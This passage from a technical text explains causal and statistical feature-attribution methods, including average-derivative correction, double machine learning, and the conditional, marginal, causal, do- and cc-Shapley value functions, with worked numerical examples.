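When the slope varies between cases, θ can be the average derivative, E[∂f/∂x], where f(x, w) is the true regression. The simplest estimate averages the gradient of a fitted model f̂ over the cases. Klyne and Shah describe a correction based on the score of X, ρ(x, w) = ∂log p(x | w)/∂x. If the density of X falls to zero at the ends of its range, integration by parts gives, for any suitably smooth function h,

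E[∂h/∂x] = −E[ρ·h].

Taking h = f − f̂ turns the unknown error in the average slope into an average of errors in prediction, which the residuals Y − f̂ reveal. The corrected estimate is therefore the average over cases of

∂f̂/∂x − ρ̂·(Y − f̂),

where ρ̂ is an estimate of the score. Its remaining bias is E[(ρ − ρ̂)(f − f̂)], again a product of two errors. If either estimate is exactly right, the bias is zero. The analyst splits the sample as before.

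Regressing residual on residual is a special case. If V is normal with variance σ², the score is −(x − m(w))/σ². If f̂ ignores X and predicts Y from W alone, its gradient is zero everywhere, but the correction is the product of the two residuals divided by σ², which averages to the true slope.

The identity also shows that the error in the sine example is much smaller for the average slope than for individual slopes. There |h| is never larger than 1/n, so the error in the population average slope is at most E|ρ|/n, even though individual slopes can be off by n. The errors cancel less completely in a finite sample, and with n = 10 and 1,000 cases, the average gradient would typically still be off by about 0.2.

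Klyne and Shah smooth trees before using them. They replace the prediction at x with a weighted average of the predictions at nearby values of x, and choose the widest smoothing that does not noticeably worsen predictions on held-out data. They prove that, under mild conditions, the smoothed model predicts about as well as the original and its slopes converge to the true ones. Estimating the score is harder because it requires the density of X at every value of W. They simplify this by assuming that W changes only the mean and spread of X, not the shape of its distribution.

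None of this helps if X does not vary independently of the covariates. When X₁ = X₂, predicting X₁ from X₂ leaves a residual of zero for every case, so the final step has no variation to fit. This failure is more informative than an arbitrary gradient of (c, 2 − c) because it shows that the data cannot separate the two slopes.

Double machine learning also does not remove hidden confounding, because it can adjust only for recorded variables. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the effect of X was +1 and the slope of the conditional mean was −0.5, an analyst who had not recorded U would get an estimate close to −0.5. Ahrens and colleagues stress that the method cannot replace reasoning about which assumptions connect the data to a causal effect.

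## Shapley values: filling in missing features by conditional or marginal expectation

Shapley values are among the most popular attribution scores. They divide among the features the whole gap between a model's output for one case and its average output, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a small change to one input. In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should share what they earn together. His solution was to let the members join one at a time, credit each with the rise in earnings when they join, and average each member's credit over every possible joining order. In an explanation, the features are the members and the output is what they earn.

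Let v(S) be the value of a subset S of the n features. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets that do not contain j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, so

φ_1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this division has:

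- The scores add up to the value of all the features minus the value of none.
- Two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- A feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two other value functions, each score is the sum of the scores from those two.

These properties all concern v but do not specify what it should be. A model requires a number for every input, so an analyst must decide how to fill in the features outside S.

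### Two ways to fill in the missing features

The conditional value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among cases that share the known values. The marginal value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where R is the set of missing features. To compute it, the analyst writes the known values into every case and averages the outputs. Some researchers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold" and the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold".

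The first hospital shows the difference. The model f(x, z) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.5z fits the hospital's data perfectly. Its output is 0.45 on average and 0.8 for a high-risk patient who had the treatment.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no features known | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value with only the treatment known | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Value with only the risk level known | 0.76 | 0.70 |
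| Value with both known | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Shapley value of the treatment** | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| **Shapley value of the risk level** | 0.205 | 0.25 |

When only the treatment is known, the conditional value is 0.70 and the marginal value is 0.55. These are the complication rates we found earlier by observing the treatment and by setting it. In the conditional version, the treatment adds 0.25 if it comes first, because treated patients are mostly high-risk. It adds only 0.04 if it comes second, because most high-risk patients receive the treatment anyway. In the marginal version, it adds 0.1 in either order.

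### How SHAP came to compute marginal values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the method and software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. They define SHAP values with the conditional value function. Conditional averages are hard to estimate because few or no cases in the data may share all the known values, so they then assume that the features are independent, which makes the two value functions equal.

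Their Kernel SHAP algorithm avoids going through all 2ⁿ subsets of features by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of them. For each sampled subset, it takes rows from the training data, replaces the subset's features with their known values and averages the model's outputs, as a partial dependence plot does. It therefore computes marginal scores whether or not the features are independent. Aas and colleagues regard this as a defect and propose ways to estimate the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues reply that the marginal averages, which were meant as an approximation, are the right quantity, and that replacing them with conditional ones makes SHAP worse.

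Tree SHAP, the version for decision trees, has caused further confusion. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, classify it as a conditional method. But Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones in a data set on drug use. Janzing and colleagues note that the software's tree explainer later switched to marginal expectations. Anyone reading an old SHAP plot therefore needs to know which version of the software produced it.

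### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues support their argument with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which has two binary inputs but uses only the first. In the data, the two features are always equal and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is 0.5. In the case considered here, both features are 1.

In the conditional version, knowing either feature reveals the output, so every non-empty subset has a value of 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

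In the marginal version, setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change the distribution of x₁, so the average output stays at 0.5. The second feature never adds anything, so it gets 0 and the first gets 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues explain that the conditional result is consistent with the rule that a feature which adds nothing gets zero, because the rule is about v. In the conditional version, x₂ adds to v even though f does not depend on it.

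### The formula for a linear model

Let f(x₁, x₂) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features have a mean of zero, a variance of one and a correlation of r. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, so that the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is r·x₁, and the other way round. The conditional values are

v(∅) = b₀,

v({1}) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁,

v({2}) = b₀ + b₂x₂ + r·b₁x₂,

v({1, 2}) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

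If feature 1 comes first, it adds b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁. If it comes second, it adds b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂. The average of the two is the conditional score,

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂),

which Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also gives. In the marginal version the terms with r disappear and the score is b₁x₁. If the model does not use feature 1, so that b₁ = 0, the marginal score is zero but the conditional score is (r/2)·b₂x₁.

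The two scores agree when r = 0 and also whenever b₂x₁ = b₁x₂. If two features are always equal and have equal weights, the scores agree in every case, even though the features' correlation is 1. Independence is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary. For nonlinear models, zero correlation is not sufficient. If X₂ equals X₁ with a randomly chosen sign, the two features are uncorrelated, but x₂ still determines the output of f = x₁².

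In the earlier Gaussian example, the conditional score of X averages a confounded comparison and an adjusted one. The model f(x, u) = x − 3u had the correct slope of +1 for X, but the slope of the conditional mean was −0.5 because of confounding by U. At x = 2 and u = 1, the output is −1, and the marginal scores are 2 for X and −3 for U. When we compute the conditional score, X adds −1 if it comes first, which is the confounded slope times 2. If U comes first, we already expect X to be 1, so finding that it is 2 adds +1. The conditional score of X is the average of these two contributions, which is zero.

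The marginal score is not a derivative either. If feature 1 has a mean of μ₁, its marginal score is b₁(x₁ − μ₁), the slope times the distance from the mean. The score is zero for a case at the mean, however steep the slope, and it has opposite signs on the two sides. (Lundberg and Lee give the starting value for a linear model as its intercept. It has to be the average output, as Aas and colleagues have it, or the scores will not generally add up to the output.)

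Sundararajan and Najmi object that two features can get different scores even when the model is x₁ + x₂ and both have the value 2. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, because the feature whose value is further from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from the average.

### What it means for a feature to be missing

Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the output given only the features in S. If "best" means the smallest average squared error, this is the conditional expectation. Ignoring the dependence between the known and unknown features would make the guess worse.

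Janzing and colleagues instead want to find out how much each input contributes to the output. Observing x₁ changes what we expect of x₂, so the change in the conditional expectation is partly due to x₂. Setting the copy of x₁ that the model receives doesn't change what we expect of x₂, and the marginal expectation is the average output after x₁ is set this way.

Rozenfeld calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. For two features, the conditional score equals the average of two causal scores, one computed as if X₁ influenced X₂ and the other as if X₂ influenced X₁. This identity is correct, but it supports Rozenfeld's conclusion only if the score is supposed to measure a causal contribution. Aas and colleagues use the correlation to predict the missing feature, which does not require either feature to influence the other.

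### Features that the model does not use

Janzing and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that a feature the model does not use gets a score of zero. Frye and colleagues object that whether a model uses a feature can depend on an arbitrary choice of formula. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on every realistic input, but the marginal scores give all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. Conditional scores are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, because they are computed only from those inputs.

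The choice between marginal and conditional expectation matters for detecting discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The retrained model's marginal score for sex, averaged over the data set, was zero, but the two models' conditional scores were similar.

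However, a conditional score cannot show that a model is reconstructing a person's sex. If a model uses only occupation, and occupations differ by sex, sex will generally get a nonzero conditional score too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a harmless example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal score was zero, but it had a clear conditional score because it is correlated with the features the model used. Chen and colleagues suggest using such scores to look for reliance on a sensitive feature that a model formally excludes, and add that a simple analysis of correlations could also find it.

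### Inputs that cannot occur

Like permutation importance and partial dependence plots, the marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁X₂. To find the value of the set {X₁, X₂}, the analyst combines a case's X₁ and X₂ with values of X₃ from other cases, which almost never equal X₁X₂.

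Frye and colleagues measured how often this leads to wrong explanations of a model that detects outliers. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. The model identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Far fewer of the conditional explanations were wrong.

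The errors arise because combining two normal cases often produces an outlier. The model correctly flags these combinations, so its output is already high before the five unusual features are added. The marginal scores accurately describe how the model responds to its inputs, but they are a poor guide to what was unusual about the case.

Rozenfeld considers unrealistic inputs a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, that analysts can often at least partly fix. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose such a fix. Their value function is

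v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z],

where Z is a set of realistic inputs. The analyst sets the known features as in the marginal version, then uses a classifier to discard combinations outside Z. Changing the model outside Z no longer affects the scores. But discarding unrealistic combinations can bring back the dependence between features that the marginal version removes. In the example with two equal features, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). After setting x₂ to 1, only (1, 1) remains, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.25 again. The compromise can help when features are only partly dependent, but it cannot separate features that always move together.

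### What the experiments measure

Both sides also ran experiments in which their own version was more accurate. Janzing and colleagues simulated linear models with 3 and 10 normally distributed features, some with a coefficient of zero. They also used smartphone recordings of people's activities, with 561 features and 10,299 cases. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its output for a random case. The marginal scores were closer to the correct values than the conditional ones in all these experiments.

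They took the correct value for feature j to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. This is a natural way to divide the output of a linear model, but it is also exactly the marginal score. The marginal version could therefore be wrong only through estimation error, while the conditional version would usually be wrong even with perfect estimates.

Aas and colleagues instead took the exact conditional scores as the truth, in simulations with 3 and 10 features. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all their own methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These results show that their software estimates conditional scores well. Neither set of experiments is evidence about which score an analyst should want, because both measure accuracy against a score chosen in advance.

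### The costs of the conditional version

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They object to the marginal version's unrealistic inputs, but the conditional version requires much more modelling. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each needs its own distribution of the missing features given the known ones. Aas and colleagues approximate these distributions by assuming a convenient shape, such as the normal distribution, or by giving more weight to cases similar to the one being explained. Frye and colleagues train a second model, either to generate the missing features or to predict the output directly from incomplete inputs. Taufiq and colleagues point out that training a model on incomplete inputs is harder than training the original one. Errors in these extra models cause errors in the explanation.

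Even with perfect estimates, conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose U appears twice in the Gaussian example, perhaps in two different units. X now comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds −1. In the other two-thirds, it follows at least one copy of U and adds +1. The conditional score of X rises from 0 to 1/3, and the combined score of the two copies of U goes from −1 to −4/3, although the model's output is the same for every case. The marginal score of X remains 2.

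Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results, depending on whether they list a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is better in general. Marginal scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". Chen and colleagues find that each suits one of the two applications they study.

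The first application concerns people refused a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

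That result follows from the formula. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal score equals the drop in log odds when that feature is set to its average value. The experiment confirms that marginal scores help people find the inputs that would change the model's output, but it does not test whether an applicant who made those changes would be more likely to repay.

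The second application is to discover which genes matter. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes up to any position in the list, because it also credits genes that the lasso dropped.

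The conditional calculation also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect. That can be acceptable for a list of candidates to test in the laboratory, but a high score is not evidence that a particular gene has an effect. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal scores did about as well once the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and so spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

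Frye and colleagues define "true to the data" precisely. If a model predicts as well as possible, its conditional value function is E[Y | X_S = x_S], the best prediction of the outcome from the features in S. They checked this with a model that predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the accuracy of these models among the features. The resulting scores were nearly the same as those from applying the conditional version to a single model.

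So conditional scores describe how well features predict the outcome, including any confounding in the data. Another of Frye and colleagues' examples has the same pattern as the first hospital, except that the treatment slightly lowers the risk of death at each level of severity. Treated patients still die more often because they are sicker. Frye and colleagues average each feature's scores for the correct label over all cases and interpret the result as the feature's share of the model's accuracy. The treatment's conditional share is positive because knowing who was treated helps to predict who will die. Its marginal share is negative, which Frye and colleagues consider an error because the treatment does not make the model less accurate. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the positive share that the treatment increases the risk of death.

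### What a score of zero means

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach the disagreement by asking what it means for a feature to be unimportant. They distinguish several kinds of irrelevance, including when the model does not use the feature, when the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known, and when setting the feature has no effect on the outcome. They point out that the meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends on the value function. The table applies this to the conditional and marginal versions.

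| Reason for calling a feature irrelevant | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use it | Always zero | Can be non-zero |
| It never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known | Can be non-zero | Always zero |
| It adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known | Can be non-zero | Can be non-zero |
| Changing it in the world would not change the outcome | Can be non-zero | Can be non-zero |

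The example with f = x₁ and two equal features explains the conditional entry in the first row. For the marginal entry in the second row, consider f = x₁ + x₂ − x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are always equal and unrelated to x₁. The output is always x₁, so x₂ gives no information about it, but the marginal version fills in x₂ and x₃ without keeping them equal and gives both a nonzero score.

The word "conditional" makes the third row easy to misread. When two features are always equal, neither adds information once the other is known, but the conditional version still divides the credit between them because a Shapley value also counts what a feature adds when the others are missing. Raskutti and colleagues show the same thing for Shapley values based on prediction error. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, X₁ is redundant once X₃ is known, but it gets credit from the subsets that leave X₃ out.

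In simulations, a Shapley method of this type did worse than every other method at recognising such redundant features. MinShap, an alternative that takes the minimum over subsets instead of the average, gave them a value of zero. But on a breast cancer data set with many correlated features, MinShap gave zero to all 300 features.

The converses of the guarantees in the table can also fail. A feature can matter and still get a score of zero, because a Shapley value averages contributions, and positive and negative ones can cancel. This is why the conditional score of X was zero in the Gaussian example. For the marginal version, let f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent with means 0 and 1, and take the input (1, −1). Feature 1 contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its score is zero, although changing it would change the output. Raskutti and colleagues do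 not claim that such cancellation is common in practice.

(Their formal result for the marginal version needs a correction. As written, it implies that a feature gets zero if setting that feature alone never changes the average output. If both features in f = x₁x₂ are independent with means of zero, that condition holds for x₁, but its score is x₁x₂/2. The proof works if setting the feature makes no difference to any subset.)

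### "Interventional" refers to the model's inputs

The fourth row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to act on an explanation. The marginal version measures the effects of changing the numbers the model receives, not the effects of changing things in the world. Many papers call it "interventional SHAP", which can suggest otherwise. Taufiq and colleagues note that other researchers use "interventional" for Shapley values that account for how the real features influence one another, and that the marginal version is the special case in which the inputs do not affect one another.

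Specialists also mix up the labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists papers by Aas and by Frye as examples of the interventional approach, although both papers argue for conditional expectations.

A model that predicts wet streets from raincoats gives raincoats a nonzero marginal score on most days, although they have no effect on the streets. Conversely, Raskutti and colleagues describe a system in which X determines M, and M determines Y. A model that uses only M predicts Y perfectly and gives X a marginal score of zero, although changing X in the world would change Y.

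## Shapley values defined by interventions in the world

When the marginal version of Shapley values sets one input, it leaves the others alone, even if the corresponding real features would change. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, let them change. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the intervention acts on the real features, not on the copies that the model receives. Setting a feature therefore changes only what lies downstream of it, whereas the conditional version has no such direction. If the model's inputs include a person's age and education, learning the education also changes the expected age, although nobody can change a person's age by granting a degree, as Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*.

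### The same data with the arrow reversed

Heskes and colleagues compare graphs that produce identical data. Their model is f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, which does not depend on x₁. Both features have a mean of zero, and the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. In the chain, X₁ influences X₂, as when X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature and the output is a forecast of bike rentals. In the fork, X₂ influences X₁. Here X₂ could be the season, X₁ the temperature and the output a forecast of hotel bookings.

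Suppose β = 10, α = 0.8, and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The output is then 10, and its average is 0. Setting X₁ to 1 in the chain raises X₂ by 0.8 and the output by 8 on average, but in the fork it changes neither.

| | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Value with only X₁ set | 8 | 0 |
| Value with only X₂ set | 10 | 10 |
| Value with both set | 10 | 10 |
| **Causal scores of X₁ and X₂** | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| Conditional scores | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
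| Marginal scores | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |

Only the causal scores depend on the direction of the arrow. In each column, they match either the conditional or the marginal scores because this model ignores X₁, but in general they match neither. In the example of the two hospitals, the model uses both features. For a treated patient with Z = 1, the treatment has a conditional score of 0.145 and a marginal score of 0.10 in both hospitals. Its causal score is 0.07 where risk influences treatment and 0.175 where treatment influences blood pressure.

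Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. When a feature is added to the set fixed by intervention, the direct effect is the change in the average output if the distribution of the remaining features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change caused by the intervention's effect on that distribution. Marginal scores contain only direct effects. In the chain, the season's score of 4 is entirely indirect and the temperature's score of 6 is entirely direct.

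The season's total effect on the output is 8, and its score is half of that. In one of the two orders, the temperature is already fixed when the season is added, so the season can no longer change the output. A causal Shapley value therefore need not equal the effect of setting the feature, even when the graph is correct.

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed an asymmetric version that counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. It gives 8 to the season and 2 to the temperature. Heskes and colleagues think this version may suit chains of events with a clear order in time, but they show that it is unstable. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst draws an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 0.5, although neither the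 data nor the model has changed.

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to the asymmetric version because a cause that always joins first gets no credit for what it does in combination with its effects. They also object to the symmetric version, arguing that it makes no sense to set an effect to its observed value without also setting its cause. But the do-operator normally means setting a variable without changing its causes, as when someone heats a greenhouse in January. Their own method scores the arrows of the graph instead of the features. They say it is meant to explain individual outputs, not to estimate causal effects in a population.

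A model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 °C on both days. The marginal Shapley values were nearly the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal Shapley values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, so they could reflect that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

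### Explaining the output or the outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with the real outcome:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

They call the resulting scores do-Shapley values. If Y is the output of a model, these are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, and some later papers use the two names interchangeably. The scores for a real outcome can be very different from those for a model's output. One example is the hospital model that received only the treatment, f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. For a treated patient, the treatment's score for the output is 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 in both hospitals. Its score for the outcome is also 0.25 in the hospital where the treatment acts partly through blood pressure, but only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the one where risk confounds the comparison.

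Scores for the outcome also omit the noise in the actual outcome, because they add up to the difference between the expected outcome for a case with these features and the overall average. Parafita and colleagues prove that the noise can have its own score, without changing the others, if it is simply added to the outcome and nothing unmeasured confounds the outcome. If somebody earns $5,000 more than we would predict from the causes of salary in the graph, the noise gets a score of $5,000.

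### What do-Shapley values require

An analyst can run a model on any input but cannot observe the same patient under different interventions. Estimating do-Shapley values from recorded data therefore requires every interventional expectation in the formula to be identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded data determine its value. The formula has one such expectation for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features.

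Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition that a computer can check quickly: no feature may be connected to anything it directly influences by a chain of hidden common causes. The condition fails, for example, when a treatment directly affects the outcome and an unrecorded trait affects both. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) later proved that if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any combination. If any single-feature effect is not identifiable, the scores are not identifiable without further assumptions.

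When there are no hidden common causes at all, the formula is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x] · Π p(x_i | earlier features).

The sum runs over the values of the features outside S, and the product has one factor for each of those features. "Earlier" refers to the causal order. Features in S stay at their set values, and the others respond to their causes as usual. If no feature influences another and no hidden cause links a feature to the outcome, the product becomes p(x_R), where R is the set of features outside S. The sum is then the back-door formula, so the do-Shapley values are the marginal Shapley values of the true regression function.

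### Three estimators

Jung and colleagues offer three ways to estimate each expectation. In the first hospital, all three should give 0.55 for the complication rate if everybody were treated.

The weighting estimator uses only treated patients and divides each one's outcome by the probability of treatment at that patient's risk level. High-risk patients get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and low-risk patients a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. With 320 complications in the high-risk group and 30 in the low-risk group, the estimate is (320 × 1.25 + 30 × 5)/1,000 = 0.55. The regression estimator is the earlier back-door calculation with predicted outcomes in place of observed rates.

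The third estimator applies double machine learning, which combines two imperfect predictions so that their errors multiply. It starts from the regression estimate and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors. Suppose the regression ignores risk and predicts 0.7 for every treated patient. This is too low by 0.1 for the 400 high-risk patients and too high by 0.4 for the 100 low-risk ones, so the correction is

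(400 × 1.25 × 0.1 − 100 × 5 × 0.4)/1,000 = −0.15,

and 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero at each risk level and the weights do no harm.

When S contains several features that influence one another, the method works backwards through the causal order, fitting a regression and applying a correction at each step. As before, the analyst splits the sample. To avoid going through every subset, the method averages over M random orders in which features are added.

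Jung and colleagues prove that, with N cases, the error of the third estimator has terms of order 1/√M and 1/√N, plus products of a weighting error and a regression error. The estimate therefore converges to the true score if either the weighting model or the regression model is right at every step. It converges at the usual 1/√N rate if both errors shrink at least as fast as N^(−1/4) and M also grows. The proof covers bounded outcomes, discrete features and the two simple types of graph described above. It assumes the graph is correct, so an omitted confounder would still bias the estimate.

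They tested the estimators on three small graphs, with 50 simulated data sets and up to 1,000 cases. With no added errors, all three estimators did about equally well. When they made one of the models wrong, the double-machine-learning estimate still converged. Its feature rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true rankings in the three graphs, compared with −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for the conditional version. The true rankings came from exact do-Shapley values, so, as in the earlier comparisons of Shapley versions, these figures do not show which kind of score is better.

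### One learned model for all subsets

Using a separate formula for each subset of features becomes impractical in large graphs. Parafita and colleagues avoid these formulas with an approach they call estimand-agnostic. They train a single structural causal model, usually made of neural networks, to reproduce the recorded data. The analyst supplies the graph, and training fits the assignments. To find the value of a subset, they set its features in the learned model and simulate the outcome.

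If an expectation is identifiable, it has the same value in any two models with the same graph and the same distribution of recorded data. A learned model with the true graph that fits this distribution perfectly therefore gives the right value, even if its assignments are not the true ones.

In 30 repetitions of a simulation with 1,000 cases each, the models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate scores, and a linear model did poorly at both. Parafita and colleagues did not compare their approach with the estimators of Jung and colleagues, which would have needed adapting by hand for each subset. They acknowledge that their approach is not doubly robust and is sensitive to errors in the graph.

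Many subsets also have the same value. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so {A, B} and {B} have the same value. In general, a feature is redundant in a subset if the others block every directed path from it to the outcome. The algorithm of Parafita and colleagues removes redundant features before each calculation and stores the results. In random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of being present, the share of subsets it had to evaluate approached 10% as the number of features grew. With 100 features and 1,000 random orders, it saved less, reducing the calculation time from 26 minutes to 21. It saves nothing if every feature influences the outcome directly, as is also the case for a model that uses all its inputs.

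Witter and colleagues use this redundancy to compute Shapley values exactly. They group all subsets that reduce to the same smaller set, calculate the total weight of each group in the Shapley formula, and evaluate the group once. For a chain of 20 features, this takes 21 evaluations instead of 1,048,576, because among the features that are set, only the last in the chain matters. The number of groups depends on the graph and can be as high as 2ⁿ, but it was often far lower across 156 real data sets. When the limit on evaluations was too low to cover every group, an estimator that never evaluates the same group twice reduced the error, by several orders of magnitude as the limit approached the number of groups.

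These tests concern computation only. Nobody knows the true graphs of the 156 data sets, so Witter and colleagues used an algorithm to learn graphs from the data and treated the resulting models as the truth. Because a learned graph may be wrong, a score computed exactly from it can still be wrong about the world.

### Features that are symptoms of the outcome

Do-Shapley values have little to say when the outcome causes the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C and on diabetes Y:

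G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise.

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average intake is 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Neither glucose nor one breakfast causes diabetes, so both do-Shapley values are zero. These values are correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know what a high reading indicates.

Conditional Shapley values give glucose a positive association with diabetes, but they also give carbohydrates a negative one, which wrongly suggests that a large breakfast protects against the disease. This happens because glucose is a collider. With a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% after an average breakfast but only about 2% if the carbohydrate intake was 100, because the breakfast then explains the reading. Causal Shapley values of the model's output have the same problem. In the earlier suppressor example, they also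 give clothes a score of −½ per kilogram, even though putting on a heavier coat leaves the output unchanged.

Martin and Haufe propose to set the other features but only observe the feature they are scoring. Each contribution is

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)].

Setting glucose deletes the arrows into it from diabetes and carbohydrates, so it creates no association between them, and the carbohydrate score is zero. Glucose keeps its positive association. In a second simulation, high body mass index had a negative conditional score for type 2 diabetes but a positive cc-Shapley value. A further experiment with 3,000 random linear models measured how one feature's coefficient changed when a second feature was taken into account. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, while setting it left the coefficient about the same.

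A cc-Shapley value does not measure the scored feature's causal effect, because the method observes that feature rather than intervening on it. Glucose, for example, gets a positive score for diabetes because it is a symptom of the disease. The method removes collider bias but not confounding. In the first hospital, the treatment's cc-Shapley value is 0.145, exactly equal to its conditional score, because the first term still compares treated patients with a healthier general population. Estimating what a treatment does therefore requires a different score.

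It is also expensive, since every feature and every subset require two fitted models, and it assumes a known graph with no hidden confounders.

### When nobody knows the graph

All of these scores depend on a causal graph, which analysts rarely have. Heskes and colleagues reduce the requirement to a partial order of groups of features. For the bike data, they put the long-term trend first, the season second and the weather third, without saying how temperature, humidity and wind affect one another. For each group, the analyst only has to say whether its features are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. When all the features are in one group, the causal scores equal the marginal scores if the features have a common cause, and the conditional scores if they influence one another. The two older versions therefore correspond to opposite assumptions about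 the graph, so an analyst who uses either one is still making a causal assumption.

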